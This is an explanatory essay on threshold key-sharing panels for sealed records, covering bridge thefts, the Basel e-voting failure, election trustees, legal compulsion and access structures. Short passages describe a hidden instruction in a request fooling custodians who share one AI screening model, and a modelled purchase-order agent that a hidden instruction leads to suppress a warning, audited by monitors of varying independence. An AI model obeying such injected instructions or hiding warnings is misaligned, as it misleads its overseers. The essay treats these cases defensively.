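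If nine custodians had each carried an independent 5% risk of losing their key, the chance of losing five keys would have been 0.003%. But one company's systems could produce five signatures, enough to meet the threshold, and nobody could have seen this by counting validators. A list of owners would have shown only four of the five. Finding the fifth required checking what each company's systems could still do, regardless of the current agreement.

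Sky Mavis then raised the threshold to eight. This makes theft harder, but an 8-of-9 rule fails as soon as two keys are missing, so one outage at a company that still ran four validators could stop everything.

Harmony, another blockchain, lost about $100 million in June 2022 from a bridge that needed only two of five keys. Harmony said that it had encrypted the keys twice and that no single machine could read more than one of them, but the attackers decrypted several anyway. The low threshold made the theft easier, and Harmony later raised it to four of five. But a higher threshold offers little protection if a single intruder can collect keys from the same organization one after another.

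On February 21, 2025, attackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit without stealing a key. They had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and altered the web page that Bybit's signers used. Three signers approved what the page showed as a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, but the page sent a different transfer to their signing devices, which displayed it in a form that people could hardly check.

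The same trick would work on sealed records. A compromised portal could show every custodian a valid request for the pump-seal order while sending their devices a request to unlock a different record. The panel would then open the wrong record even if every custodian acted honestly and carefully.

### The ballot box that stayed shut in Basel

A single cause can also make several shares useless at once. On March 8, 2026, the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not count 2,048 electronic votes in a national referendum. Officials had tried three USB sticks, "all with the correct code, but none of them worked", a government spokesperson said in Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). He added that the people working that day had used the sticks countless times before.

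If each stick had a 1% chance of failing and they failed independently, all three would fail once in a million attempts. A shared cause is a far better explanation, but the public still doesn't know what it was, or even whether all three sticks were faulty. In Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Interpellation Nr. 24 (März 2026) betreffend «USB-Gate»* (2026), a member of the cantonal parliament pointed to conflicting statements about whether the problem affected one stick or several, and asked how the canton stored the sticks and whether it had a backup.

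The canton's rules do concentrate some responsibility in one group. According to Staatskanzlei Basel-Stadt's *E-Voting Basel-Stadt* (2025), the managers of electronic voting install the voting software, store the hardware and delete the data. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* had covered the infrastructure and organizational measures in Basel-Stadt and three other cantons, but this outside review did not prevent the failure.

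The canton first said there were no signs of manipulation by third parties, according to Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt*. Prosecutors then announced that police specialists had found indications supporting an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, and the canton ordered an external investigation, according to Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted*. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery*, by a security researcher who has looked for flaws in the Swiss system for years, suggests that someone with physical access entered wrong PINs until the sticks erased themselves. This is conjecture, and it assumes that the sticks held the electoral board's passwords, which no official account has confirmed.

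Neither investigation appears to have published findings as of early December 2026. On March 17, the cantonal government accepted a voter's complaint and found that the failure had violated her political rights. She appealed because she also wanted a ruling on whether officials had neglected their duty of care, but the Federal Supreme Court declared the appeal inadmissible, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026). The trials in Basel-Stadt were still suspended on November 30.

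The uncounted votes didn't change any result. But one record can decide a dispute, so a panel that couldn't open the pump-seal record might reach a different decision.

### What election trustees do in practice

Elections have used split keys for years. Benaloh and colleagues reviewed how four places organized their trustees, the equivalent of custodians, and found that in all four the trustees depended on an authority for expert help, hardware and software.

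Estonia, at least in an early version of its system, kept a single decryption key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. Several officials had to insert their own tokens before the device would decrypt anything. Although the officials shared permission to use the key, a flaw in the device would expose it whatever they did.

UCLouvain, a Belgian university, took more care with one of its elections. Outside experts gave the trustees laptops without hard drives or network connections, started the laptops from CDs, and destroyed the CDs afterwards. The key-generation code was short enough for an expert to review during the meeting. But the trustees still relied on the same experts, the same kind of laptop and the same code.

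In Switzerland, Swiss Post holds four keys on machines with four different operating systems, so a flaw in Windows shouldn't expose the keys on the other three machines. Several expert teams run the machines, but all seem to answer to Swiss Post. The cantons hold other keys, which adds independence unless they also rely on Swiss Post for their software and equipment. Benaloh and colleagues couldn't determine whether they do.

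The weakest arrangement was in Franklin County, Idaho, during the 2022 general election. The trustees were ordinary citizens using devices and software they had been given. Each device needed its trustee's fingerprint, but the election administrator kept all the devices in safes, along with thumb drives containing copies of the keys, so anyone who could open the safes didn't need a fingerprint. Splitting the key therefore did almost nothing to divide control, though the stakes were low because 113 ballots were cast and no record linked the paper ballots to voters.

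The administrator didn't need a bad motive to keep those copies. If a trustee loses a key, as happened in the IACR election, the public is likely to blame the organizer and the technology supplier rather than the volunteer, so both have a strong incentive to keep spare copies of every key. A company that sells panels for sealed records would have the same incentive, since a customer who can't open a record will complain to the vendor first.

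Benaloh and colleagues conclude that, in practice, trustees mostly press the buttons they are told to press, on devices they can't check. If a curious authority asked for a few extra decryptions, probably nobody would notice. The researchers would prefer well-trained trustees who bring their own equipment and inspect what they decrypt, but they don't expect this to become common soon.

Sealed-record panels have some advantages over these elections. Their custodians can be institutions with technical staff, they may serve for years, and the companies can pay them. But threshold systems make it harder for custodians to avoid sharing a software supplier. The simplest way to generate a joint key takes about a dozen lines of Python, but decryption then requires every share. Software that sets up a true threshold is so much longer that even an expert may be uncomfortable reviewing it on the day.

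### Replacing trustees with attested hardware

Since human trustees add so little, Benaloh and colleagues propose replacing them with secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that run a program in isolation from the rest of the computer. The enclaves would hold the shares. An enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running and what that program did. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

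Several enclaves running open-source code would generate the key together and regularly replace their shares. If one failed, the others would make its share useless and could admit a replacement. They would log every decryption and erase their shares after the election. The election administrator would have to publish the attestations, so the public could see every decryption, provided enough of the devices worked as advertised.

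For sealed records, the manufacturer could learn from a complete log that someone had opened its order, which it might otherwise never discover. But by then, that person would already have seen the ceiling price.

The enclaves also decrypt whatever the administrator submits. That is acceptable in an election, because observers can compare the log with the ballots that needed counting. But nobody knows in advance which sealed records ought to be opened, so someone has to decide whether each request is valid. If one administrator decides for every enclave, the panel again has a single point of failure.

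The hardware has problems too. Hardware security modules resist physical attack well but are expensive and complicated to run. Enclaves are cheaper, but researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from them by observing side effects of their computations. An enclave also loses its contents when the power goes off, and saving its state elsewhere can let someone restore an old copy and use the key without leaving an entry in the log. The pump-seal panel may need its enclaves for four years, compared with perhaps a month for an election.

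Benaloh and colleagues name two enclave technologies, one from Intel and one from AMD. If five custodians used only these two, at least three would depend on the same manufacturer. A single flaw in that manufacturer's design could then expose every record that any three of the five can open.

Attested devices make more sense as equipment for custodians than as replacements for them. The trust company, the archive and the nonprofit could each keep a share in a device from a different manufacturer, and each would still decide whether to use its share. With the device, a custodian could prove that its share had never been used in an unlogged opening, which it can't prove alone.

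### Drawing up a dependency grid

The companies can look for common causes by listing the custodians across the top of a grid and the things they depend on down the side. Suppose the pump-seal panel gives these answers:

| Dependency | Manufacturer | Supplier | Trust company | University archive | Nonprofit | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decryption software | Vendor A | Vendor A | Vendor A | Vendor A | Vendor A | 5 |
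| Screen that shows a request | Vendor A | Vendor A | Vendor A | Message from the arbitrator | Vendor A | 4 |
| Hosting | Cloud 1 | Own server | Cloud 1 | Own server | Cloud 1 | 3 |
| Outside IT contractor | None | None | Firm M | None | Firm M | 2 |
| Device that stores the share | Maker X | Maker Y | Maker X | Maker Y | Maker Z | 2 |
| Main source of money | Own sales | Own sales | Many clients | Grants | The manufacturer | 2 |

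The first three rows exceed the limit of two. The contractor's row doesn't, but Firm M looks after two neutral custodians, so a manufacturer that bribed one of the firm's technicians could get both custodians' shares and add its own. The last row shows that the nonprofit isn't neutral.

Replacing the nonprofit with one that has other funders, its own server and its own IT staff fixes three rows. The hosting row falls to two shares, only one of them held by a neutral custodian, and the contractor and funding rows each fall to one. The device row was already acceptable because each neutral custodian uses a device from a different maker.

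Vendor A is harder to replace because software from different vendors would have to follow the same protocol closely enough to work on one key, and official standards don't exist yet. Until they do, the companies can insist on open-source code and have the neutral custodians install updates a few weeks apart. A malicious update would then reach only one neutral at first, giving the others time to hear about it. Staggering updates doesn't help against a flaw that was there from the start. The screen is easier to fix, because custodians can get the details of a request directly from the arbitrator and use a separate program to check that the label belongs to the locked key.

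Shared dependencies can do different kinds of damage. If Cloud 1 stores readable shares, a break-in exposes them, but if it only carries messages to a device in the custodian's own office, an outage delays the opening without exposing the shares. The companies should note beside each row whether a failure could expose a share, disable it, or mislead the custodian who holds it.

Some rows of the grid are easy to forget. Custodians have to recognize one another when they generate the key, and if a single company issues all their digital certificates, that company could undermine the whole arrangement. Benaloh and colleagues describe one election system that avoids this problem because its operators are advised to meet in person and compare their keys. Custodians may also use AI models to screen requests. If three of them use the same model, one hidden instruction in a request could fool all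 three. The grid also needs a row for government, because one government may be able to compel several custodians.

### Questions to ask and evidence to demand

Custodians may not know what they have in common. Two small hosting companies can both rent their servers from the same cloud provider, and neither customer may have any reason to look into it. The companies should ask about the people and systems that can reach a share, and ask for something other than the custodian's word:

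| Question | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|
| Who can change the software that uses your share? | The list of administrator accounts, the update history and a hash of the program now running |
| Who else has a copy of your share or could restore one? | Backup locations, the access list and a restoration in front of a witness |
| Whose outage would stop you from answering? | Hosting contracts, including subcontractors |
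| Who pays you, and who can overrule or dismiss the person who approves requests? | Accounts, contracts and declarations of conflicts of interest |
| Who else can sign or approve on your behalf? | Current permissions in the system itself, not only the written agreement |
| How do you know which record a request would open? | A demonstration that uses a source other than the vendor's screen |

Asking whether anyone else could sign on a custodian's behalf would have uncovered the forgotten permission at Ronin, and asking about copies would have uncovered the thumb drives in Idaho.

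If a custodian can't or won't answer, the companies should fill the empty cell with the most common entry in that row. Ghanem and Al-Bander have a similar rule, "unknown is not independent", which limits the grade of an auditor that doesn't disclose its technology. They also insist on knowing which configuration is actually running, because a program can load fewer safeguards than one would expect from its name and version number.

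### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor from 0 to 3 on three scales. Their rubric, slightly shortened, is:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the two share | How far others could alter the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools, safeguards and hosting | It is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organization | A different model version, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The provider controls the logs |
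| 2 | A separate organization that the audited company pays | Different model, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Logs are signed, and outsiders witness them |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays it | No shared AI component, and an independent route to the data | Attested hardware produces the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an adversary can attack the weakest point. If we replace "auditor" with "custodian", the university archive would get a 2 for control, because the two companies pay it, and a 1 for technology, because it runs Vendor A's software on its own server. If its only evidence is a completed questionnaire, it gets a 0 for evidence and therefore a 0 overall. Vendor logs would raise the overall grade to 1. Different software and witnessed logs together would raise it to 2.

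In the paper's model of an agent that handles purchase orders, whether an auditor shares the agent's technology matters more than who employs the auditor. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the agent suppress a warning and the agent misses it. An external firm that uses the agent's own model family, with signed and witnessed logs, finds and reports the problem 8.9% of the time. An internal team with different technology and attested evidence does so 51.6% of the time. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs and say the results are not measurements of real agents, so the figures illustrate their argument but do not test it.

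The rubric works better for judging evidence than for approving a panel. It compares two parties at a time, but a panel of five has ten pairs. A low grade for one pair may be harmless if those two can't open or block anything together. Grade 2 also allows a shared cloud, which would be dangerous if it gave access to three shares. The companies shouldn't assume that a 2 on one scale is as good as a 2 on another, a limitation that Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge. The companies should first count shares with the grid, then use the evidence scale to decide how far to trust each cell.

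### Running a trial opening

A trial with a dummy record can reveal dependencies that questionnaires have missed. The trial should use the panel's real key, because a trial with a test key would not check the shares that open the real records. Threshold decryption makes this safe, since the custodians' partial results unlock only the dummy.

1. A tester whom both companies accept writes a random phrase into a dummy record, makes the file as large as the largest real record, and has the usual software seal it.
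2. All five custodians send partial results. The tester combines them in each of the ten possible groups of three, and every group should recover the phrase.
3. The custodians repeat the trial with one shared service switched off. In the original grid, switching off Cloud 1 leaves only the supplier and the archive, one share short of an opening.
4. Each custodian restores its share from a backup onto a spare device and takes part again.
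5. Without warning, the tester sends a false request. Vendor A's screen describes one dummy record, but the locked key belongs to another. If three custodians approve it, an attacker could do to this panel what the thieves did to Bybit.

The test includes a large file because a system can cut off a record and still produce a valid hash of what remains. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a survey of public web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at the same size, the survey tool's limit of about 8 megabytes. Each hash was correct only for the beginning of the file. For the same reason, the tester should report whether each trial finished, which shares and services it covered, and what it left out.

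Passing trials is weak evidence that an event that would disable several custodians together is rare. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the panel has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without seeing it. The panel learns more by switching off a service, because this immediately shows how many custodians depend on it.

The companies should run the first trial before the panel seals any real records, and repeat it whenever a custodian changes its software, hosting or staff. Basel-Stadt discovered its problem during a preparatory step and told the federal government on March 5, three days before the referendum, when many people had already voted. The number of votes in the electronic ballot box still rose from about 1,800 on Friday to 2,048 on Saturday, and members of parliament asked in their questions whether the canton had closed the online channel or posted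 a warning. If a trial opening fails, the logging software should immediately stop sealing records under that key. If at least t working shares remain, the custodians can use them to issue new ones before another share fails.

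## Spreading shares across legal systems

A court order can expose a record just as a break-in can, so the dependency grid has a row for government. If four custodians of a 4-of-7 panel are in one country, a judge there can order all four to help open a record at the same time. However separate they are in other ways, the four protect the record from that government no better than one custodian would. The Clipper chip's two escrow agents were an extreme case, since both answered to the president.

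An order to surrender a share does more damage than an order to use it, because a surrendered share helps to open every record under that key rather than just one. A government can also forbid a custodian to help, for example by imposing sanctions on one of the companies.

Lavabit, a small US email provider, had to surrender a key in 2013. Investigators wanted data about one customer, Edward Snowden, but the key protected the traffic of about 400,000 customers. The owner, Ladar Levison, first delivered it as 11 pages of tiny type. A judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day until Levison supplied a usable copy. Levison then closed the company, and a gag order prevented him from telling his customers why. An appeals court upheld the penalty without deciding whether the government may demand such a key, because Levison hadn't raised his objections in time.

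### What the main laws can demand

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 ended a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that US investigators with a warrant based on probable cause can make certain technology companies disclose communications in their possession, custody or control, wherever the data is. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) also treats control, not location, as the deciding factor. The law did not change which companies fall under US jurisdiction, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department announces publication of white paper on the CLOUD Act*. A German archive with no US business is therefore safer if it keeps its share in its own building than if it keeps a readable backup with a US cloud company, which a US court can order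 to produce the backup.

The Act applies to companies that carry communications or store data for the public. A trust company that keeps a share on its own device doesn't appear to be one, though no court seems to have considered the question. Being outside the Act would give a US trust company little protection, because a grand jury can subpoena it directly and a corporation has no right to refuse on grounds of self-incrimination. It is less clear whether a court could make the company compute a partial decryption. In 2016 the FBI sought an order making Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then dropped the case when someone else unlocked the phone.

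Other governments dislike the Act's reach. In a memo dated November 23, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave US diplomats until December 19 to contest foreign objections to it, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026). France and the EU are considering protections against demands made under the Act.

Since August 18, 2026, the EU e-Evidence Regulation has let a judicial authority in one member state order a service provider in another to produce data, though Denmark does not take part. The provider usually has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, according to CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules*. A company that ignores such orders risks a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence*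 (2026). The rules may not be fully applied for a while, because Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in implementation among member states.

The European Union restricted these orders to criminal proceedings. To get the contents of messages, the authority generally needs a judge's approval and an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. It can also ask a company that stores a customer's data to keep the order secret from that customer.

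The definition of a service provider includes businesses that store data for customers, if storage is a defining part of the service. It excludes financial services, and legal or accounting services in which storage is incidental. The definition probably excludes a law firm that keeps a key share in its safe, but it may include a start-up whose business is storing key shares. Nobody has tested whether a share counts as data that such an order can cover. The official text from the Council of the European Union (2023) creates no duty to decrypt, so an order to the company that hosts the pump-seal record would produce only an encrypted file. Investigators would have to use national law to obtain the shares.

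Under **Article 48 of the GDPR**, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Other legal grounds for a transfer remain available. The rule binds any company that controls or processes personal data under the GDPR. Companies that break the GDPR's transfer rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

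A key share is a random-looking number that reveals nothing about anyone, so a custodian may not be handling personal data. But a partial decryption could help a foreign court read an employee's name, and whether Article 48 covers partial decryptions is untested. Even if it does, a US court can order a company within its reach to comply and leave the company to face the European fine. Article 48 gives a German custodian a reason to resist, but the panel shouldn't count on it.

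**UK notices.** Under section 49 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, an authority that has lawfully obtained encrypted data, or is likely to, can require anyone who possesses a key to disclose the data in readable form. Section 56 defines a key as data that helps to make other data readable "with or without other keys", which fits a key share. The authority must have permission and must reasonably believe that the demand is necessary and proportionate and that it has no other practicable way to read the data. The demand can be necessary to prevent crime, protect national security or carry out any public authority's statutory duties.

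Under the Home Office's official code of practice, *Investigation of Protected Electronic Information* (2018), an authority can serve separate notices on all the holders of a split key, or on enough of them to open the data together. It can also serve a single holder who agrees to seek the others' help. Refusing to comply with a notice is a crime, and so is breaching a secrecy requirement attached to it.

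A custodian that can't open the record alone may still have to hand over the key material it has. It should offer a partial decryption instead of its share. The partial decryption also fits the definition of a key, because it helps make the data readable when combined with others, but it exposes only one record. The code supports this approach, since under it investigators should ask for readable data wherever practical and take particular care with keys that protect several items.

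A technical capability notice, by contrast, requires a telecommunications company to maintain the ability to provide access before investigators ask for any particular data. The recipient may not reveal the notice, even to the US Congress, according to FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025). Apple received one aimed at an iCloud feature that keeps encryption keys on users' devices, and withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain later narrowed its demand to UK users and that Apple is challenging it. The government refused to confirm the notice for almost two years, until a tribunal confirmed it on November 19, 2026. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) adds that a hearing on whether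 the notice is lawful should take place in the first half of 2027.

A trust company is probably not a telecommunications company, but the law defines the term broadly, and the firm that runs the panel's software might qualify. A single notice requiring this firm to keep copies of the shares could defeat the whole panel, wherever the custodians were.

The answer therefore depends on how a custodian keeps its share:

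| Instrument | Trust company, share on its own device | Firm that stores shares for customers | Cloud company that hosts a custodian's backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act | Probably outside, but a subpoena can reach it | Untested | Inside, if under US jurisdiction |
| e-Evidence Regulation | Probably outside | Untested | Probably inside, but with no duty to decrypt |
| GDPR Article 48 | Untested protection | Untested protection | Protects personal data; untested for a share |
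| UK section 49 notice | Inside | Inside | Inside, if it possesses the share |
| UK technical capability notice | Probably outside | Untested | Possibly inside |

### Dividing seven shares 3-2-2

If the companies want to resist compulsion, no single legal system should be able to reach t custodians. The panel should also still be able to open the records if one legal system blocks every custodian it can reach, so the limit of n − t shares applies to each legal system too.

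Suppose a 4-of-7 panel has three custodians in the United States, two in Germany and two in Britain:

| Legal systems that cooperate | Shares | Enough to open? |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 3 | No |
| Germany alone | 2 | No |
| Britain alone | 2 | No |
| United States and Germany | 5 | Yes |
| United States and Britain | 5 | Yes |
| Germany and Britain, without the United States | 4 | Yes, if all four respond |

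The companies should count each custodian under every legal system that can compel it to hand over its share, so the counts can add up to more than seven. If one German custodian keeps a readable copy of its share with a US cloud company, US courts can reach four shares and the protection is lost. A British bank with a New York branch may also count under both British and US law. Custodians in France and Germany are only partly separate, because an e-Evidence order from one country can reach a custodian in the other.

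The division also leaves little slack. If the US government compels its three custodians, it needs only one more share, perhaps from a hacked or bribed custodian abroad. If the US custodians drop out, all four of the others must respond. With the earlier estimates of a 5% chance that a share is misused and a 10% chance that it is missing, the risks for neutral custodians are:

| Panel and division | Improper opening after the largest system compels its custodians | Lock-out after the largest system blocks its custodians |
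|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5, divided 2-2-1 | 14.3% | 27.1% |
| 4-of-7, divided 3-2-2 | 18.5% | 34.4% |
| 5-of-9, divided 3-3-3 | 3.3% | 11.4% |
| 4-of-7, divided 2-2-2-1 | 2.3% | 8.1% |

Moving one of the three US shares to a fourth country helps more than adding two custodians in the existing three.

Two governments that work together could open a record under any of these panels. Britain and the United States have had an agreement since 2022 that lets each side's investigators send orders directly to the other's service providers in serious criminal cases. The companies could prevent any pair of governments from opening a record by raising the threshold to six, but any one government could then keep the record shut by blocking its own custodians.

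The threshold also hinders legitimate court orders. A US judge who orders the pump-seal record opened can compel only three custodians and needs a share from a fourth in Germany or Britain.

### The internet's root-zone key

The domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. The root-zone key, at the top of the system, anchors the digital signatures that protect those translations. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps copies of the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia.

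Each site has seven volunteer officers, and at least three of them must take part before staff can use a device there. Seven more volunteers hold recovery shares, and any five of them could help restore the key from a backup after a disaster. ICANN chooses these 21 volunteers from applicants in the internet community, looking for people with good reputations from a range of countries. They can't work for ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

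Choosing officers from different countries adds limited protection because their smartcards stay in safe-deposit boxes at the two US sites, and the officers take home only the keys to the boxes. If a US court could have a locksmith open the boxes, it wouldn't need the cooperation of an officer abroad. For sealed records, each share has to be kept in the same country as its holder.

The arrangement has been disrupted before. In February 2020, a safe at the California site wouldn't open, and ICANN postponed a signing ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled it. According to ICANN, the pandemic then made attendance remote-only. Several officers sent their box keys to ICANN, whose staff used the cards while the officers watched by video. The staff signed nine months of material at once to avoid another early ceremony. This kept the system running, but it temporarily gave those officers'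 physical control to the organization they were supposed to check. A later hardware upgrade required a new root-zone key, and IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives October 11, 2026, as the scheduled date for the switch.

The officers also have an easier job than custodians of sealed records. They follow a published script on a known date, anyone can check the resulting signatures, and nobody asks them to choose between a court's demands and a company's.

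### drand and the League of Entropy

drand is a network that publishes random numbers at regular intervals for uses such as blockchains and lotteries. Its operators, a coalition called the League of Entropy, each hold a share of the key that produces the numbers. According to drand's *Join us as a partner!*, the League has 15 independent organizations. The League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* instead counts more than twenty, with members in countries including Chile, Switzerland and France. Neither page has a date, so the current number is uncertain.

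Applicants to the League of Entropy need experience running critical infrastructure. They first operate a node on a test network, and those that perform well can move to the main one. drand's *QRL joins The League of Entropy* (2021) describes members evaluating and voting on newcomers every quarter.

drand's software uses a bare majority by default, which would be 8-of-15 for 15 organizations with one node each. The partner page gives neither the live threshold nor a history of outages, so it doesn't tell an outsider how close the network has come to stopping. A list of countries doesn't settle whether one government could compel a majority either, because some members do business in several.

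The League's handling of departures is worth copying. Karma, a site that tracks project funding, lists a ceremony for every quarter of 2026 in which the members replace their shares, a process called resharing. If a 20-member network with a threshold of 11 lost five members and did not reshare, it could survive only four more losses. If the remaining 15 reshared with a threshold of eight, they could survive seven. A fixed schedule also helps legally, because a custodian that destroyed its old share just after receiving an order could be accused of obstruction.

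In 2023 the League replaced one of its networks, fastnet, after finding that its code departed from a cryptographic standard. People also use drand to lock messages until a chosen time, and a message locked to a retired network can't be opened unless somebody keeps the network running or releases its key. A panel holding the key to sealed records would need a plan for old records before it retired that key.

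### Escrows for allegations

*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2020) presents a design whose central concern is coercion. Someone who has suffered harassment may be willing to accuse a powerful person only if others do too. An allegation escrow keeps each accusation secret until enough people have accused the same person. Project Callisto, which was running in 13 universities with more than 100,000 students, used a single trusted organization for this, and the accused could put pressure on that organization.

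Arun and colleagues divide each allegation among several escrows, which can be in different political and geographic domains. The escrows compare allegations without reading them. Each accuser chooses how many matching allegations must exist before the escrows reveal that person's allegation. If three people with matching allegations choose 2, 3 and 5, the escrows reveal nothing, because the third person requires five. If a fourth person then chooses 3, the escrows reveal the allegations with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3 and keep the one with a threshold of 5 secret.

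Someone who controls fewer than half the escrows learns nothing about the accusations. But any one escrow can halt the process by refusing to cooperate. The others can identify it, which may shame a lazy operator into cooperating but won't persuade one whose government has ordered it to stop. The design therefore protects secrecy against one government much better than it protects access. Arun and colleagues built a prototype that ran fast enough for practical use, but it can't show how real institutions would respond to a court order.

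The matching rule could suit some agent records. An operator's customers might each be unsure whether an agent had misled them, and custodians could open the relevant records once five customers had complained. The operator's rivals could file false complaints, so the custodians would need to know the complainants' identities, as Arun and colleagues require for accusers.

### Helping a valid order to cross borders

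Treaties are the slowest way for the US judge to get a fourth share. Under the Hague Evidence Convention, a court in a civil case can send a letter of request to the authorities in another member country, which then obtain the evidence under their own law. This can take months, and some countries restrict requests for documents before trial. The faster agreements under the CLOUD Act don't help with pump seals because they cover only serious crime, not civil or commercial inquiries (HSF Kramer, *US DOJ issues white paper addressing CLOUD Act*, 2019).

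The companies can avoid most of the delay if every custodian agrees in advance to act on certain orders. The contract should name the court or tribunal, describe the disputes covered and set a deadline for the partial decryption. It should also require that both companies have had notice and a chance to object, since an agreement to obey any court order would defeat the purpose of dividing the shares. For the German custodians, the companies should also settle in advance the legal basis for sending personal data abroad. The GDPR allows some transfers that are necessary for legal claims.

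A contract can't override local law. If a German court forbids a custodian to help, the custodian has to obey, and if a British authority serves a secret notice, the custodian may have to act without telling either company. The contract should excuse custodians in both cases, and the shares have to be divided so that no single country can block an opening or force one.

An arbitration award is easier to enforce abroad than a court judgment because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, under which their courts enforce foreign awards with limited exceptions. The custodians should sign the arbitration agreement too, since an arbitrator normally has no power over anyone who hasn't signed it. The agreement should also let the arbitrator issue the decision to open a record as an award, because courts in some countries won't enforce a procedural order.

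The companies must also choose a seat, the country whose law governs the arbitration and whose courts can set aside the award. With a 3-2-2 panel, they should avoid a seat in the United States, because its courts could then both overturn the arbitrator's award and compel the largest group of custodians. A seat in Britain or Germany separates those powers better, though its courts could still influence the holders of two shares.

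Spreading shares across legal systems is excessive for two Ohio companies that disagree over $54,000 and trust their local courts. They can keep every share in the United States, where one judge can require the holders to open the record. A 3-2-2 panel makes more sense if the manufacturer is German and the supplier American, and each worries that the other's government might want to read its orders.

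## Writing opening rules that give custodians different roles

The German manufacturer and the American supplier could get more protection from the 3-2-2 panel without adding a custodian. Under the 4-of-7 rule, a US government that compels its three custodians needs only one more share from abroad. The companies could instead require two of the three national groups to agree before a record opens, and count a group as agreeing only when at least two of its members do. The US government would then need both German custodians or both British ones. If each share has a 5% risk of misuse, the chance that the government gets the foreign shares it needs is 0.5%, compared with 18.5% under the 4-of-7 rule.

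This would lock the companies out more often. A single missing German custodian would disable the German group. If each share is missing 10% of the time, the panel would fail to open a record 4.5% of the time even without government interference, compared with 0.27% under the 4-of-7 rule.

An opening rule, which cryptographers call an access structure, specifies every combination of custodians that can open a record. A flat threshold only counts custodians, while other rules also depend on who they are. Under any sensible rule, a group that can open a record can still open it when another custodian joins. Adding a share therefore can't block an opening. To give a custodian a veto, the companies have to make its share necessary for opening the record.

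### Giving some custodians more shares

The simplest way to favor a custodian is to give it several shares of an ordinary threshold scheme, as Shamir suggested in 1979. The number of shares is the custodian's weight, and the threshold becomes a quota that the combined weights of the agreeing custodians must reach.

Suppose the trust company has a weight of 3, the university archive and the nonprofit have 2 each, and the quota is 4. The trust company seems to have the most say. But any two of the three custodians reach the quota and none reaches it alone, so this is a 2-of-3 panel with extra paperwork. Other quotas produce quite different panels from the same weights:

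| Quota | Who can open a record | Power of the trust company | Power of each other custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust company alone, or the other two together | 75% | 25% |
| 4 | Any two | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | The trust company with either of the others | 75% | 25% |
| 6 or 7 | All three | 25% | 25% |

The last two columns show the Banzhaf index, which measures how often a custodian's decision matters.

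Weights have technical drawbacks too. Gustavus Simmons, who worked on control systems at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, objected that the most senior people have to guard the most key material. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, Simmons (1990) had in mind people who memorize codes, most of whom, he pointed out, can't remember even 12 random characters. But a trust company with a storage device can keep three shares as easily as one.

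Large weights are still clumsy, because a custodian with a weight of 34 needs 34 shares. Farràs and Guiot's *Revisiting Beimel-Weinreb Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing Schemes* describes more compact methods, but some of them round the weights, which slightly changes who can open the records. This can be serious on a small panel. With weights of 34, 33 and 33 and a quota of 67, the records can't be opened without the first custodian. If the weights are rounded to 1 each and the quota is set to 2, the other two custodians can open them alone.

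### Checking who has power

To calculate a custodian's Banzhaf index, list every combination of the other custodians, including the empty one. Count those that can't open a record without this custodian but can with it, and divide by the number of combinations:

Banzhaf index = (combinations in which the custodian is decisive) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

The other two custodians can form four combinations: neither, the archive alone, the nonprofit alone, or both. With a quota of 4, the trust company is decisive when exactly one of them agrees, so its index is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Each of the others has the same index.

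The lawyer John Banzhaf published the idea in 1965, but the geneticist Lionel Penrose had worked out essentially the same measure in 1946, according to Felsenthal and Machover's *Voting Power Measurement* (2004). Walther recounts in *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value* that New York courts later accepted it as a measure of voting power.

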